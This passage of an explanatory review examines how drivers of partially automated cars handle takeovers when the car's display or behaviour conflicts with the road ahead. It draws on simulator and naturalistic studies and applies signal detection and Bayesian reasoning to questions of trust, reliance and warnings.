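# Driver takeover and over-reliance in partially automated cars when information conflicts

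## Partial automation, takeovers and conflicting information

A partially automated car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible for driving. Systems that do this include Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise. They handle long stretches of ordinary road so well that the driver has little to do, but they still make errors that the driver has to correct, sometimes within a few seconds.

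Suppose a driver has such a system switched on. The display shows a green symbol, which means the system is active, and a picture of a clear lane. The car holds its speed, but through the windscreen the driver sees a vehicle standing still in the same lane. The display and the car's steady motion both suggest that the driver doesn't need to act, while the view ahead calls for braking. Information is conflicting when two cues available to the driver call for different responses and at least one of them comes from a technical system. In this example the driver should brake, and a driver who waits for the car to do it is over-relying on it. In other cases the driver should let the car act. It may slow for a pedestrian whom the driver has not seen, and a driver who presses the accelerator to cancel the braking is under-relying on it. Because the correct response varies from case to case, researchers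 have to establish it before they can score anybody's behaviour.

### What Level 2 and Level 3 ask of the driver

*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021), also published as SAE J3016, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed but has only a limited ability to detect objects and events. The driver does the rest of the detection and supervises the system at all times. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system performs the entire driving task under set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. The driver may look away but must take over when the car issues a takeover request.

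The difference between the levels is clearest when a component fails. In one of the standard's examples, a steering feature loses a camera, displays a malfunction message and switches itself off at the same time, so the driver must resume steering immediately. This feature is Level 1, which automates steering or speed but not both; a Level 2 driver has the same duty to step in. A Level 3 system that loses a radar sensor issues a takeover request and keeps driving at reduced speed for several seconds, an interval that drivers at the lower levels cannot count on.

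The standard's levels describe the role that a design assigns to the driver, whatever the driver actually does, so a person who stops watching at Level 2 is still the driver. The standard's term "system failure" does not cover brief lapses by a Level 2 feature that come from the limits of its design. If the car's sensors cannot reliably detect stationary vehicles, driving towards one is not a system failure under this definition. The car may therefore have no malfunction to report, which is one reason why a Level 2 driver cannot wait for a warning.

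Much of the research on takeovers concerns Level 3, and its results do not necessarily apply to Level 2. In a typical Level 3 study, participants read or watch a video until a signal sounds, and the experimenter measures how quickly they resume driving. The Level 2 driver in the opening case should already be looking at the road, which ought to save time. But that driver hears no signal and has to realize without help that the car is wrong, which may take longer or never happen. Level 3 takeover times therefore can't safely be used as an upper or lower limit for Level 2. Results for the physical part of the response, moving a foot to the brake, probably transfer better than the rest.

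*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of automation at Level 2 and above, almost all of them in driving simulators. It excluded four records in which participants had to keep a hand on the wheel, although many Level 2 cars on the road require this. It also excluded 16 records in which drivers received more than one prompt to take over at different moments, such as an obstacle that came into view three seconds before the request, because nobody could tell which prompt the drivers had responded to. This rule was sensible for measuring takeover time, but it also removed many of the situations in which what the driver sees conflicts with the car's messages.

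Drivers may not know which level of automation they are using or what it implies. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, call the distinction between Levels 2 and 3 "both highly technical and highly tenuous". They expect most drivers to assume that a system works well once it is on and will warn them if it does not, which is roughly right for Level 3 but wrong for Level 2. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, examined how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels, and found that what the taxonomy offers does not match what these groups understand and need. They add that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise.

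### A takeover, step by step

In a takeover, the driver resumes steering, braking or both. In the case of the stopped vehicle, the takeover begins when the driver notices something, perhaps a shape that is growing too quickly. The driver looks directly at it, and may also check the mirrors or glance at the display. The driver then has to understand that the vehicle is stationary and in this lane, and that the car is not slowing down. Next, the driver decides whether to intervene and, if so, whether to brake or steer around the vehicle. The driver puts their hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedal, brakes or steers, and finally stabilises the car, keeping it in its lane and clear of other traffic.

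These stages overlap, and conflicting information does most of its harm in the middle of the sequence. A driver may see the obstacle in good time but still lose a second or two by assuming that the car has detected it too.

Researchers can time when a driver's eyes first move, when they reach the road, when the hands reach the wheel and when the driver intervenes. The last of these is the usual measure, takeover time, which the international standard ISO 21959 runs from the request to the start of manual driving. Researchers differ on when manual driving starts. According to Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, some use the first sign of physical readiness, such as hands on the wheel or the press of a button. Others use the first deliberate input, which they usually detect when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or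 the brake pedal travels more than 10 per cent of its range. Liang and colleagues prefer the deliberate input, partly because earlier studies found that the time to physical readiness changes little from one scenario to another. People grab the wheel by reflex, so on this view the differences that matter arise in what they understand and decide.

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 takeover times, most of them means for individual experimental conditions. These values average 2.72 seconds and range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment near the bottom of the range, participants braked for a salient red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. At the top, participants had a 60-second countdown and took over after about 20 seconds, though they surely could have been quicker. Takeover time thus reflects how rushed drivers feel as well as how fast they can act, and Zhang and colleagues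 call for research that separates the two. Individual drivers' times typically have a long tail on the slow side, so, as Liang and colleagues point out, a design based on the mean leaves many people too little time.

How quickly a driver takes over is also a poor measure of takeover quality, which is how safely and smoothly they control the car afterwards. When the time between the takeover request and the hazard (the time budget) is short, drivers respond sooner but tend to drive worse afterwards, often because they overreact.

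### Requested takeovers, the driver's own initiative and silent failures

In a requested takeover, the car tells the driver to resume control. Drivers also take over on their own initiative, because they dislike how the car is approaching a junction, want to change lanes or have spotted a hazard. Such a takeover may be correct, unnecessary or harmful, depending on what the car would have done. A silent failure is an automation error that occurs without warning, so only a driver-initiated takeover can correct it.

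Partially automated cars often signal a problem with something weaker than a takeover request. Carsten and Martens describe Level 2 cars of the time, the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class, in which a steering-wheel symbol changed from green to grey when automated steering was on but not working properly. The symbol was accurate, but if no sound accompanied the change, a driver who was watching the road as required would probably notice the problem only when the car began to drift.

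Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, staged an event very close to the opening case. Participants drove a Level 2 system in a fixed-base simulator at the Technical University of Munich for 25 minutes on each of five days. Before every drive, the experimenters reminded participants to monitor the system and the surroundings. They also asked participants to keep the automation on as far as possible, to switch it off only if they felt uncomfortable or were concerned about safety, and to make the journey comfortable. A camera system warned drivers who looked away for too long. One group of 22 drivers used a system that worked without fault. A second group of 23 met five announced system limits in each drive. Four seconds before the system switched off at each limit, a message and a sound prompted them to take over.

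Late in the fifth drive, both groups approached a construction barricade in their lane, with a 10 km/h sign 50 metres before it. The car did not react to either, gave no warning, and continued to display the system as active. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.79 seconds from the sign to the barricade. Two of the 22 drivers who had experienced only a faultless system hit it, as did one of the 23 who had encountered system limits. Most drivers in both groups (19 and 15) intervened only after passing the sign. Because the car's error first became visible at the sign, how close these drivers came to a collision is more informative than the fact that they passed it. Eight of the 19 and four of the 15 came to less than 1.5 seconds from a collision, which Nkusi and colleagues class as critical.

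Drivers who had experienced takeover requests also reacted sooner, and the difference was statistically significant. Such requests may prepare people for silent failures, but the experiment cannot establish this because the researchers ran the two groups as separate studies, one in spring and one in autumn 2024, and did not assign drivers to them at random. About 35 per cent of the second group drove daily, against 14 per cent of the first, and regular driving could account for some of the difference in reaction time. The samples were also mostly young and male. The experiment gives firmer evidence that, even with repeated instructions and a gaze monitor, a few adults who seem attentive will still drive a Level 2 car into a large, visible obstacle when nothing in the car prompts them to act.

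### Trust, reliance and situation awareness

Trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. This definition comes from Lee and See (2004), and most researchers use it, as does the British Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies of Level 2 systems. Reliance is the driver's behaviour, such as leaving the system on, looking away or holding back from the brake. Trust and reliance are often correlated, but a driver can trust a system and still watch it closely, or distrust it and keep it on because their arms are tired. A trust questionnaire alone therefore cannot show what a driver will do when there is a stopped vehicle ahead.

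Over-reliance means following the automation, or leaving control to it, when the driver should intervene. Under-reliance means overriding or rejecting the automation when it is right. Trust calibration is the match between a driver's trust and what the system can do. In the Munich simulator, average trust on a five-point scale was 3.54 among drivers who had not encountered the system's limits and 3.21 among those who had. Nkusi and colleagues interpreted the lower figure as better calibrated trust.

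Matching drivers' trust to a system's reliability, known as calibration, is an incomplete goal. Carsten and Martens observe that a driver's trust in a very unreliable system may be perfectly calibrated and simply low, and that some undertrust could even help safety by keeping the driver alert. They also note that undertrust leads drivers to overrule functions that would have worked, which may also be unsafe. With a very good system, such as a car that handles 999 obstacles out of 1,000, high trust is accurate, but the driver still has to recognise the one obstacle the car can't handle. That requires knowledge of the situation at hand as well as an accurate view of the system overall.

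Situation awareness is knowing what is around the car and what will happen next. The standard account, by Endsley (1995), divides it into perception, comprehension and projection. For example, the driver perceives the vehicle ahead, comprehends that it is stopped in the car's path, and projects that the car will reach it without braking. Projection depends on understanding the automation as well as the traffic, and displays can make it harder. Carsten and Martens discuss a Tesla display from about 2017 that drew the surrounding vehicles and lane markings in detail. Seeing everything the car has detected is reassuring, but a Level 2 driver needs to know what the car has missed, and can find that out only by comparing the display with the road, which means looking away from the road each time.

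### Why long watching weakens attention

Vigilance is the ability to sustain attention over long periods, and people are poor at it when almost nothing happens. Concern that automation makes this worse predates automated cars. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process leaves the human operator to monitor it and step in when it goes wrong, so the person must handle rare, difficult moments after long spells of inactivity. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied "automation-induced complacency", in which people miss the failures of a system that has been consistently reliable. Nkusi and colleagues cite both works. Researchers describe an operator in this position as "out of the loop". A driver who is no longer steering or braking stops making the small, steady actions and corrections that keep a driver aware of the road.

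A driver who is trying to watch may lose attention because the task gives them too little to do. Researchers call this underload, and it reflects a limit of human attention. A driver may also stop trying to watch because the system seems to manage without help, which is over-reliance. A remedy for one of these problems does not necessarily help with the other.

In 2022, Greenlee and colleagues published a Level 2 simulator experiment that closely resembles the opening case. Drivers had to tell hazardously stopped vehicles from safely stopped ones. According to the Department for Transport, drivers using the automation became worse at this as the drive went on, and towards the end they increasingly reported hazards that did not exist. In manual driving, such false alarms became rarer over time.

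Studies on real roads have produced less uniform results. Several that took physiological measurements, including recordings of brain activity, found that drivers were about as engaged with Level 2 automation as without it. But those drivers were new to the technology and in real traffic, either of which may have kept them alert in a way that would not last through months of commuting. The evidence supports a decline in engagement that depends on the length of the drive and the driver's familiarity with the system, rather than a fixed loss as soon as the automation is turned on.

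The decline can also be hard to see from outside. In the Munich study, drivers looked away from the road for about 20 per cent of the time in all five drives, with no significant change. Among those whose system never reached a limit, single glances away seemed to grow longer over the first four drives, although Nkusi and colleagues did not test this statistically. The gaze monitor may also have reduced the total time drivers spent looking away. Gaze direction is in any case only a partial measure of attention. Greenlee's participants were explicitly assigned to judge stopped vehicles and still got worse at it. A camera that checks gaze direction would not necessarily detect that decline.

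## Defining the conflict and the correct response

A test of how drivers handle conflicting information begins with a written statement of which cues disagree, what the car will do if the driver does not intervene, and what the driver should therefore do. In the stopped-vehicle case, the display and the car's steady speed disagree with the view ahead. The car will hit the vehicle if the driver does not intervene, so the driver should brake.

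The statement also needs a deadline. A car travelling at 30 km/h that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 6 metres, so its driver has to start braking at least 0.7 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. A driver who brakes later has taken over but cannot stop in time. Without an agreed deadline, one researcher may count late braking as a success and another as a failure.

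### What can disagree with what

In the case of the stopped vehicle, a message conflicts with the driver's view of the road. A message can also conflict with the car's behaviour, as when the steering symbol stays green while the car drifts over the lane line in a bend. The driver should then steer, because the drift is dangerous even though the symbol is green.

Sometimes two technical systems give conflicting information. For example, a navigation app warns of a stationary vehicle beyond the next bend, while the car's display shows an open road. Neither the driver nor the car's camera can see round the bend. The driver should slow down, because the app may be using reports from further ahead, and slowing down does little harm if those reports are out of date.

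The car's plan can also conflict with what the driver wants. For example, on a foggy motorway, the car might begin to overtake a lorry that the driver would rather stay behind. Woide, Stiegemeier and Baumann (2019), in *A Methodical Approach to Examine Conflicts*, assumed that such disagreements arise when the car either acts on information that the driver can't get or drives more cautiously than the driver thinks necessary. They staged both situations on a rural road in a simulated Level 4 car, which needs no human fallback. They told participants that the car could see through fog, and asked them to question its decisions and take over if they disagreed. Most participants cancelled overtaking manoeuvres in the thickest fog, although the car could have completed them safely.

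Judged by the outcome, those drivers should have let the car continue. But taking over would be hard to criticise at Level 2, where the driver has to check that the other lane is free and cannot do so in fog. The correct response therefore depends on both the level of automation and the traffic. When the car is following a slow vehicle that the driver wants to pass, taking over and letting the car continue may both be safe, in which case a takeover is a preference rather than an error.

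### The four possible outcomes

Once the researcher has established what the car would do if left alone, every response falls into one of four cells.

| | Driver intervenes | Driver leaves the car in control |
|---|---|---|
| **Car wrong** | Correct takeover (hit) | Over-reliance (miss) |
| **Car right** | Needless takeover, or under-reliance (false alarm) | Correct reliance (correct rejection) |

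"Right" and "wrong" here describe the car's driving, which its messages may not accurately reflect. Suppose a sensor fault triggers a takeover request while the car is driving safely. A driver who responds has followed the message but taken over needlessly. At Level 3 the driver must respond to a request, so researchers should attribute the error to the warning, not the driver.

To fill in all four cells, an experiment needs events that the car can handle as well as events that it can't. *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, by He, Kanaan and Donmez, describes such pairs of events, built for 48 drivers in a Level 2 simulator. The events were designed around the cruise control's braking limit of about 2.9 metres per second squared. In one scene, the driver followed a chain of four vehicles towards a slow tractor on a curve. The front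 vehicle was 152 metres ahead and braked at 10 metres per second squared in the version that required the driver to act, compared with 213 metres and 8 metres per second squared in the version that the car could manage. Each driver met four events of each kind and was told to put safety first, use the automation as much as possible and take over only when necessary. Drivers could also intervene by lowering the cruise control's set speed, which a study that records only steering and braking would miss.

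A takeover rate alone cannot show over-reliance, because it combines takeovers when the car was wrong with takeovers when it was right. A rate of 40 per cent could mean that drivers caught most of the car's errors or that they mostly interrupted it when it was right. An experiment in which the car is always wrong avoids that ambiguity, but a driver who distrusts the car and always brakes would get a perfect score. In the Munich simulator, 20 of the 22 drivers who had used a faultless system avoided the barricade that the car ignored. We cannot tell from that count how many of them would also have braked for a barricade that the car was about to avoid.

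### Better judgement or greater readiness to intervene

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two situations apart from how ready they are to respond. It requires two proportions. H is the share of drivers who intervene when the car is wrong, and F is the share who intervene when it is right. Sensitivity is

d' = z(H) − z(F)

and the criterion is

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. The underlying model assumes that each situation gives the driver some degree of unease, which is higher on average when the car is wrong, and that the driver intervenes once the unease passes a threshold. The measure d' is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A negative c means that the driver intervenes readily, and a positive c means that the driver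 holds back.

Consider three invented interfaces.

| Interface | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 | −0.29 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 0 |

B would look better than A in an experiment that included only the car's errors, because drivers catch 80 per cent of those errors with B and 60 per cent with A. But drivers with B also intervene twice as often when the car is right, and d' is the same for both. B has made drivers more willing to intervene but no better at recognising when they should, whereas C has improved their judgement.

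These measures need more data than many driving experiments collect. If the car is wrong for 20 drivers and right for another 20, a d' of 1.1 has a 95 per cent margin of error of roughly ±0.8. Proportions of 0 or 1 also make z infinite. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a laboratory study of faulty alarms, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) dealt with perfect scores by assuming half a miss or half a false alarm.

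The criterion also depends on how often the car fails in the experiment. In He and colleagues' simulator study, half of the planned events required action, far more than any driver would meet on the road. People who expect trouble half the time will probably intervene more readily, so c measured in such a study is a poor guide to c in daily driving. Sensitivity should carry over better, provided the cues are equally easy to see.

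### How likely a failure must be to justify intervening

Whether B's extra readiness is an improvement depends on what the two possible errors cost. Let p be the chance that the car is about to fail, Cu the cost of a needless takeover and Cm the cost of a missed one. A driver who intervenes pays Cu if the car was right, so the expected cost is (1 − p)Cu. A driver who leaves the car alone pays Cm if it was wrong, an expected cost of pCm. Intervening is cheaper when pCm is greater than (1 − p)Cu, which rearranges to

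p > Cu/(Cu + Cm)

If a missed takeover is 50 times as harmful as a needless one, the driver should intervene whenever the probability that a takeover is needed exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent. This can mean intervening even when the car is very probably right.

The same weights can be used to compare A with B. Suppose the car is wrong in one encounter in 1,000. Over 1,000 encounters, B's drivers make about 200 more needless takeovers than A's and catch an extra 0.2 of a failure, or about 1,000 needless takeovers for each additional failure caught. If a missed failure counts as 50 times as bad as a needless takeover, A is the better interface. If the drivers face only suspicious encounters, of which one in 11 is a real failure, B adds only ten needless takeovers for each additional failure caught and becomes the better interface. Designers therefore need an estimate of how often the car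 fails in the situations where the interface will operate, and a simulator study with equal numbers of right and wrong events won't provide one.

The main objection to a low threshold for taking over is that takeovers are themselves risky. Woide, Colley and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior*, cite studies in which switching from automated to manual driving led to slower reactions, harsher acceleration and more crashes, and to poorer lane keeping afterwards. They conclude that the automation should stay on whenever it can handle the situation.

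Two changes to the rule can account for this objection. First, if needless takeovers sometimes cause crashes, Cu should be larger. Making it five times larger while Cm stays the same raises the threshold from 2 to 9 per cent. Second, a driver may take over from a car that is wrong and crash anyway. If a takeover succeeds with probability s, the threshold becomes Cu/(Cu + sCm), which is about 4 per cent when Cm is 50 times Cu and s is 0.5. The objection is strongest for a driver who has been reading and must suddenly steer. It is weaker for a Level 2 driver who is already watching the road and can brake gently, although braking sharply in front of a close follower is risky for anyone.

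The rule also treats the decision as a single choice between intervening and doing nothing. Drivers can also prepare by moving a foot over the brake, which takes almost no effort and is worth doing even when failure is much less likely. He and colleagues recorded such preparation separately from interventions. A driver can also take another look, which is sensible if the obstacle is five seconds away but reckless if it is one second away.

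### Combining cues that disagree

To apply the threshold, a researcher needs an estimate of p based on everything the driver can perceive. The researcher can get this from Bayes' rule by multiplying the odds of a failure before any cue arrives by a factor for each cue. The factor is the probability of the cue when the car is about to fail, divided by its probability when the car is not.

Suppose the initial odds are 0.001, or roughly one chance in 1,000. The driver then sees what looks like a stationary vehicle in the lane, and this sighting is 500 times as likely before a failure as otherwise. The odds rise to 0.5, a probability of about 33 per cent. The display shows a clear lane, which is only one fifth as likely before a failure, so it multiplies the odds by 0.2. The result is

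0.001 × 500 × 0.2 = 0.1

and odds of 0.1 correspond to a probability of 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent.

The reassuring display greatly reduces the probability of danger that the driver should infer, but at 9 per cent it is still well above the 2 per cent threshold. The driver should therefore intervene, even though about ten out of 11 such takeovers will prove needless. Most of these takeovers count as under-reliance when judged by the outcome, although all of them were correct given the evidence available at the time. To assess drivers' decisions fairly, researchers should report what the drivers could have known as well as what the car would have done. If a missed takeover were less than ten times as bad as a needless one, the same evidence would favour not intervening.

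Multiplying the factors is valid only if the cues are independent given whether the car is about to fail. That assumption is often false in a car. The display and the cruise control may both depend on one camera, so a single camera error can produce both a clear picture and a steady speed. A driver who treated the steady speed as separate reassurance and applied another factor of 0.2 would lower the probability of failure to 2 per cent, at the threshold, without having learned anything new.

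Dependence between cues can even reverse the meaning of one of them. Suppose the driver has looked properly and is certain that there is a vehicle in the lane. If the display draws whatever the sensors have detected, an empty lane on the screen suggests that the car has missed the vehicle. Suppose also that the display omits the vehicle in 90 per cent of the cases in which the car will fail to brake, and in 5 per cent of those in which it will brake. The empty lane then multiplies the odds of failure by 18 instead of 0.2, raising them from 0.5 after the sighting to 9, a probability of 90 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a driver has to know what a display represents. A driver who treats the empty lane as an independent second opinion will be reassured by it, whereas one who knows that it shows only what the car has detected will see a reason to brake at once.

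### Complying with a warning and relying on its absence

A driver can depend on a warning system by complying with it, which means taking over when a takeover request sounds, or by relying on it, which means leaving the car in control because no request has sounded. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, suggested that these might be two separate dimensions of trust, and he developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Reliance in this narrower sense matters most in a silent failure, when there is no warning to comply with.

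Warning systems, like drivers, can make false alarms and misses. For a warning system, a false alarm is a warning without a danger, and a miss is a danger without a warning. In theory, false alarms should affect only compliance, and misses should affect only reliance. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, explain that compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, the chance that there is a danger when the warning sounds. False alarms lower this value. Reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, the chance that there is no danger when the system is silent. Misses lower this value.

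Experiments support half of this theory. Dixon and colleagues had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while also reporting when a hard-to-read gauge left its safe range. Some students had no alarm for the gauge, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one that was right in only 60 per cent of 80 trials. The imperfect alarm gave either 32 false alarms and no misses, or 32 misses and no false alarms, and the students knew in advance which error to expect.

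Misses did not reduce compliance. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds to respond, probably because they checked the gauge first, and they still agreed with about a third of the false alarms. They also tracked the target worse than the perfect-alarm group while the alarm was silent. Apparently they kept checking the gauge, even though silence from their alarm always meant that it was in range.

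One possible reason for this asymmetry is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues tested this with 60 students who searched blurred images for a target digit. Before each image, a red cue signalled that the target was present or a green cue that it was absent. Feedback after every trial made both kinds of error equally visible, but the asymmetry remained. Compliance with red cues did not change measurably when green cues became less accurate. When red cues were right only 75 per cent of the time, however, students gave no weight to green cues, even though 90 per cent of those were correct. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes them stop relying on reassuring cues.

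Neither experiment involved driving. A student who keeps checking the gauge neglects the joystick, whereas a Level 2 driver is supposed to keep checking the road. False alarms might therefore make a driver watch the road more closely but respond more slowly to real warnings.

The cry-wolf effect, a term that He and colleagues take from Breznitz (1984), is people's tendency to respond late or not at all after repeated false alarms. It is difficult to avoid when dangers are rare. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and a warning sounds before 99 per cent of dangerous errors and in only 1 per cent of harmless situations, only about 9 per cent of warnings will be genuine. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, make the same point about very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. But waiting for more certainty before alerting the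 driver leaves less time to avoid the hazard, as *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* explains.

If missing a real hazard is 50 times as bad as responding to a false alarm, a driver should still respond to a warning that is genuine 9 per cent of the time. The cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make drivers respond less to warnings, is therefore reasonable only until drivers start to ignore warnings that are mostly false but still worth acting on.

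The effect of false alarms also depends on whether drivers can understand what caused them. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, studied 64 people who drove manually in a simulator. Three groups of 16 had a collision warning and a fourth had none, and half of each group also did a distracting task. For two of the groups with a warning, only five of 17 alarms accompanied an event that required action. The remaining 12 came at random for one group, while for the other they accompanied ordinary events that a driver could recognise as the cause, such as a vehicle parking. Signal detection theory labels all of these as false alarms, but the random ones lowered trust and compliance, while the understandable ones supported both. The number of false alarms is therefore not enough to predict a cry-wolf effect.

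A warning system that never errs can also weaken drivers' attention. In He and colleagues' Level 2 simulator, the car issued a takeover request whenever it could not cope and the driver had not already acted. Sixteen drivers had these requests and a display of the automation's capability, but no display of the surrounding traffic. None intervened before an event began, and they looked less at the traffic cues that foreshadowed it than drivers without requests did. He and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, although in the events that required action these drivers kept a larger minimum gap than those without requests. Waiting for a request was workable in this simulator because the absence of one always meant that the car could cope, which is not true of a car that can fail without warning.

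## Predicting when drivers follow the car and when they intervene

Drivers do not always respond correctly, so researchers cannot predict what a driver will do from the correct response alone. The same driver may leave the automation on in light traffic, switch it off in heavy rain, and watch it less closely on the fifth commute than on the first. Researchers have tried to predict these choices from how dangerous the road looks, how the system has behaved so far, how long the driver has to decide, and how much the driver says they trust the car.

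### Visible danger

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) tested the effect of danger in Level 3 automation. Forty people aged 19 to 52, with little or no experience of automated driving, drove the same 33 kilometres of motorway three times in a simulator. The experimenters did not describe the system's limits. They told participants they could do other things while the automation was on but remained responsible for safety. Participants could watch YouTube videos on a tablet.

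The first drive took place in sunshine with a highly reliable system. The second took place in heavy rain with poor visibility. During the second drive, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and participants believed half their pay depended on how well they drove.

| Average per drive | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
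| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

All three changes were statistically significant. Ebinger and colleagues report standardised effects of 1.78 for trust, 1.13 for takeovers and 0.72 for looking at the video. They seem to have divided the average change by the spread between people. Dividing it by how much the change varied from person to person, which can be calculated from the published test statistics, gives 1.64, 0.85 and 1.00. By both methods, reported trust changed more than either behaviour.

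The experiment cannot separate the effects of the rain, the swerves and the money. A swerve is an error by the car, so some of the extra takeovers may have been corrections rather than responses to risk. All the drivers also did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order made the effect harder to detect, since trust usually grows with use.

Drivers on real roads also respond to how fast a danger is growing. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers from Level 2 systems by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. The recordings come from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that can control the car or log what the manufacturer's system does. After removing turns, lane changes and stops at lights, Wang and Zhou kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver continued along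 the lane.

They describe the approach to a vehicle ahead by its looming, Λ, which is the closing speed divided by the gap. To see how people brake once they have taken over, they fitted a rule to 822 cases in which the driver went on following the same vehicle for at least five seconds:

a = −3.21 × v^0.74 × s^−0.22 × Λ

Here a is the acceleration in metres per second squared, v is the driver's speed in metres per second, and s is the gap in metres. The gap and the looming are the values from 0.34 seconds earlier. A driver travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 40 metres behind a vehicle and closing at 5 metres per second, would brake at about 1.9 metres per second squared. If the gap were 20 metres and the closing speed were the same, the driver would brake at about 4.5 metres per second squared.

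Wang and Zhou tested the rule on drivers whose data they had left out of the fitting. It predicted the gap over the next five seconds with a median error of 1.34 metres when given the other vehicle's actual motion, and 1.84 metres when it had to extrapolate that motion. A standard car-following model did about equally well, so the results do not prove that looming is the cue drivers use.

Wang and Zhou then applied the rule to the period before takeovers. Starting from the car's actual position and speed, they simulated one second of human driving and compared the result with what the automation had done. "Excess looming" is how much faster the car was closing on the vehicle ahead, relative to the gap, than the simulated human would have been. Among 1,887 approaches, 308 ended with the system disengaging within three seconds. Each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming raised the odds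 of disengagement in the next quarter of a second by about 20 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 31 per cent). At a gap of 40 metres, 0.01 per second corresponds to closing 0.4 metres per second faster.

Adding this measure improves prediction only slightly. It raised from 75.6 to 76.5 per cent the chance that the statistical model would rank a randomly chosen interval that ended in disengagement above one that did not. The car's closing speed and looming already carry most of the information.

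The recordings also show when people intervened but not whether they needed to. The car might have braked in time if the driver had waited, so the recordings do not distinguish correct takeovers from needless ones.

In some of the recordings, the logged sensor data conflicts with what was on the road. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found 323 in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of these, the vehicle was visible in the video but was missing from the sensor data, appeared there late or did not match it. It is not clear from the logs which component was at fault or what the driver's display showed.

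### Failures and repeated use

On the third drive of Ebinger and colleagues' experiment, the car twice swerved strongly into the neighbouring lane, for about 20 seconds each time. Half the participants experienced this early in the drive and half late. They rated their trust aloud eight times. Trust fell by an average of 31 per cent after an early failure and 35 per cent after a late one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.63).

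Ebinger and colleagues tracked how trust recovered among the 20 drivers in the early group. Trust was already rising ten seconds after the second failure ended and recovered fully during the rest of the drive, which lasted about 11 minutes. These drivers also looked at the road more when the car failed, then returned to the video.

Ebinger and colleagues interpret the recovery as recalibration and suggest that displays or tutoring could support it, because drivers lose the benefits of automation while they distrust it. This seems too generous to the drivers, since the car had left its lane twice within minutes and they had no reason to think that anyone had repaired it. If such failures occur at random and average two per 15-minute drive, a driver has about a 26 per cent chance of going ten minutes without one. Ten minutes without a failure is therefore weak evidence that the fault has gone,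 and drivers whose trust has fully returned may be over-relying on the car.

Longer experience of a system's limits might have a more lasting effect. In the five-day Munich study of Level 2 driving, Nkusi and colleagues found that trust in the faultless system rose gradually. Trust measured before each drive was higher at the fourth and fifth drives than at the first, with standardised effects of 0.93 and 1.04. Ratings tended to rise during a drive and fall slightly in the days between drives. On the last day, the car ignored a barricade, which lowered average trust. The study ended there, so it could not show whether trust recovered.

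Drivers who met announced system limits had lower trust than the other group, which Nkusi and colleagues attribute to those limits. However, the groups' trust already differed significantly before the first drive, when nobody had met a limit. The standardised difference was 0.74 then and 0.86 before the fifth drive. Much of the gap may therefore reflect who took part in each study rather than what happened to them in the simulator.

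The evidence on where drivers looked is also ambiguous. Drivers who met system limits spent more of their time looking at the instrument cluster, and group membership accounted for about 24 per cent of the variation that other factors left unexplained. Nkusi and colleagues regard this as better monitoring. But the takeover message appears on the instrument cluster, and drivers looking there are not watching the road. They may have learned to wait for messages, which would not help them when the car fails without showing one.

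The drivers who had met limits nevertheless responded to the barricade sooner. If we pick one driver at random from each group, there is about a 67 per cent chance that the one from this group reacted first (95 per cent confidence interval 51 to 84 per cent). Waiting for messages evidently did not cancel out whatever these drivers had gained from practice, greater caution or more frequent driving outside the laboratory.

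Ebinger's participants regained their trust within minutes, whereas the Munich drivers who met limits still trusted the car less after several days. Besides the difference at the start, this may be because these Munich drivers were reminded of the limits more often. They had to take over five times in every drive, so they never had a long faultless period like the one that followed the swerves.

### Driving skill and task load

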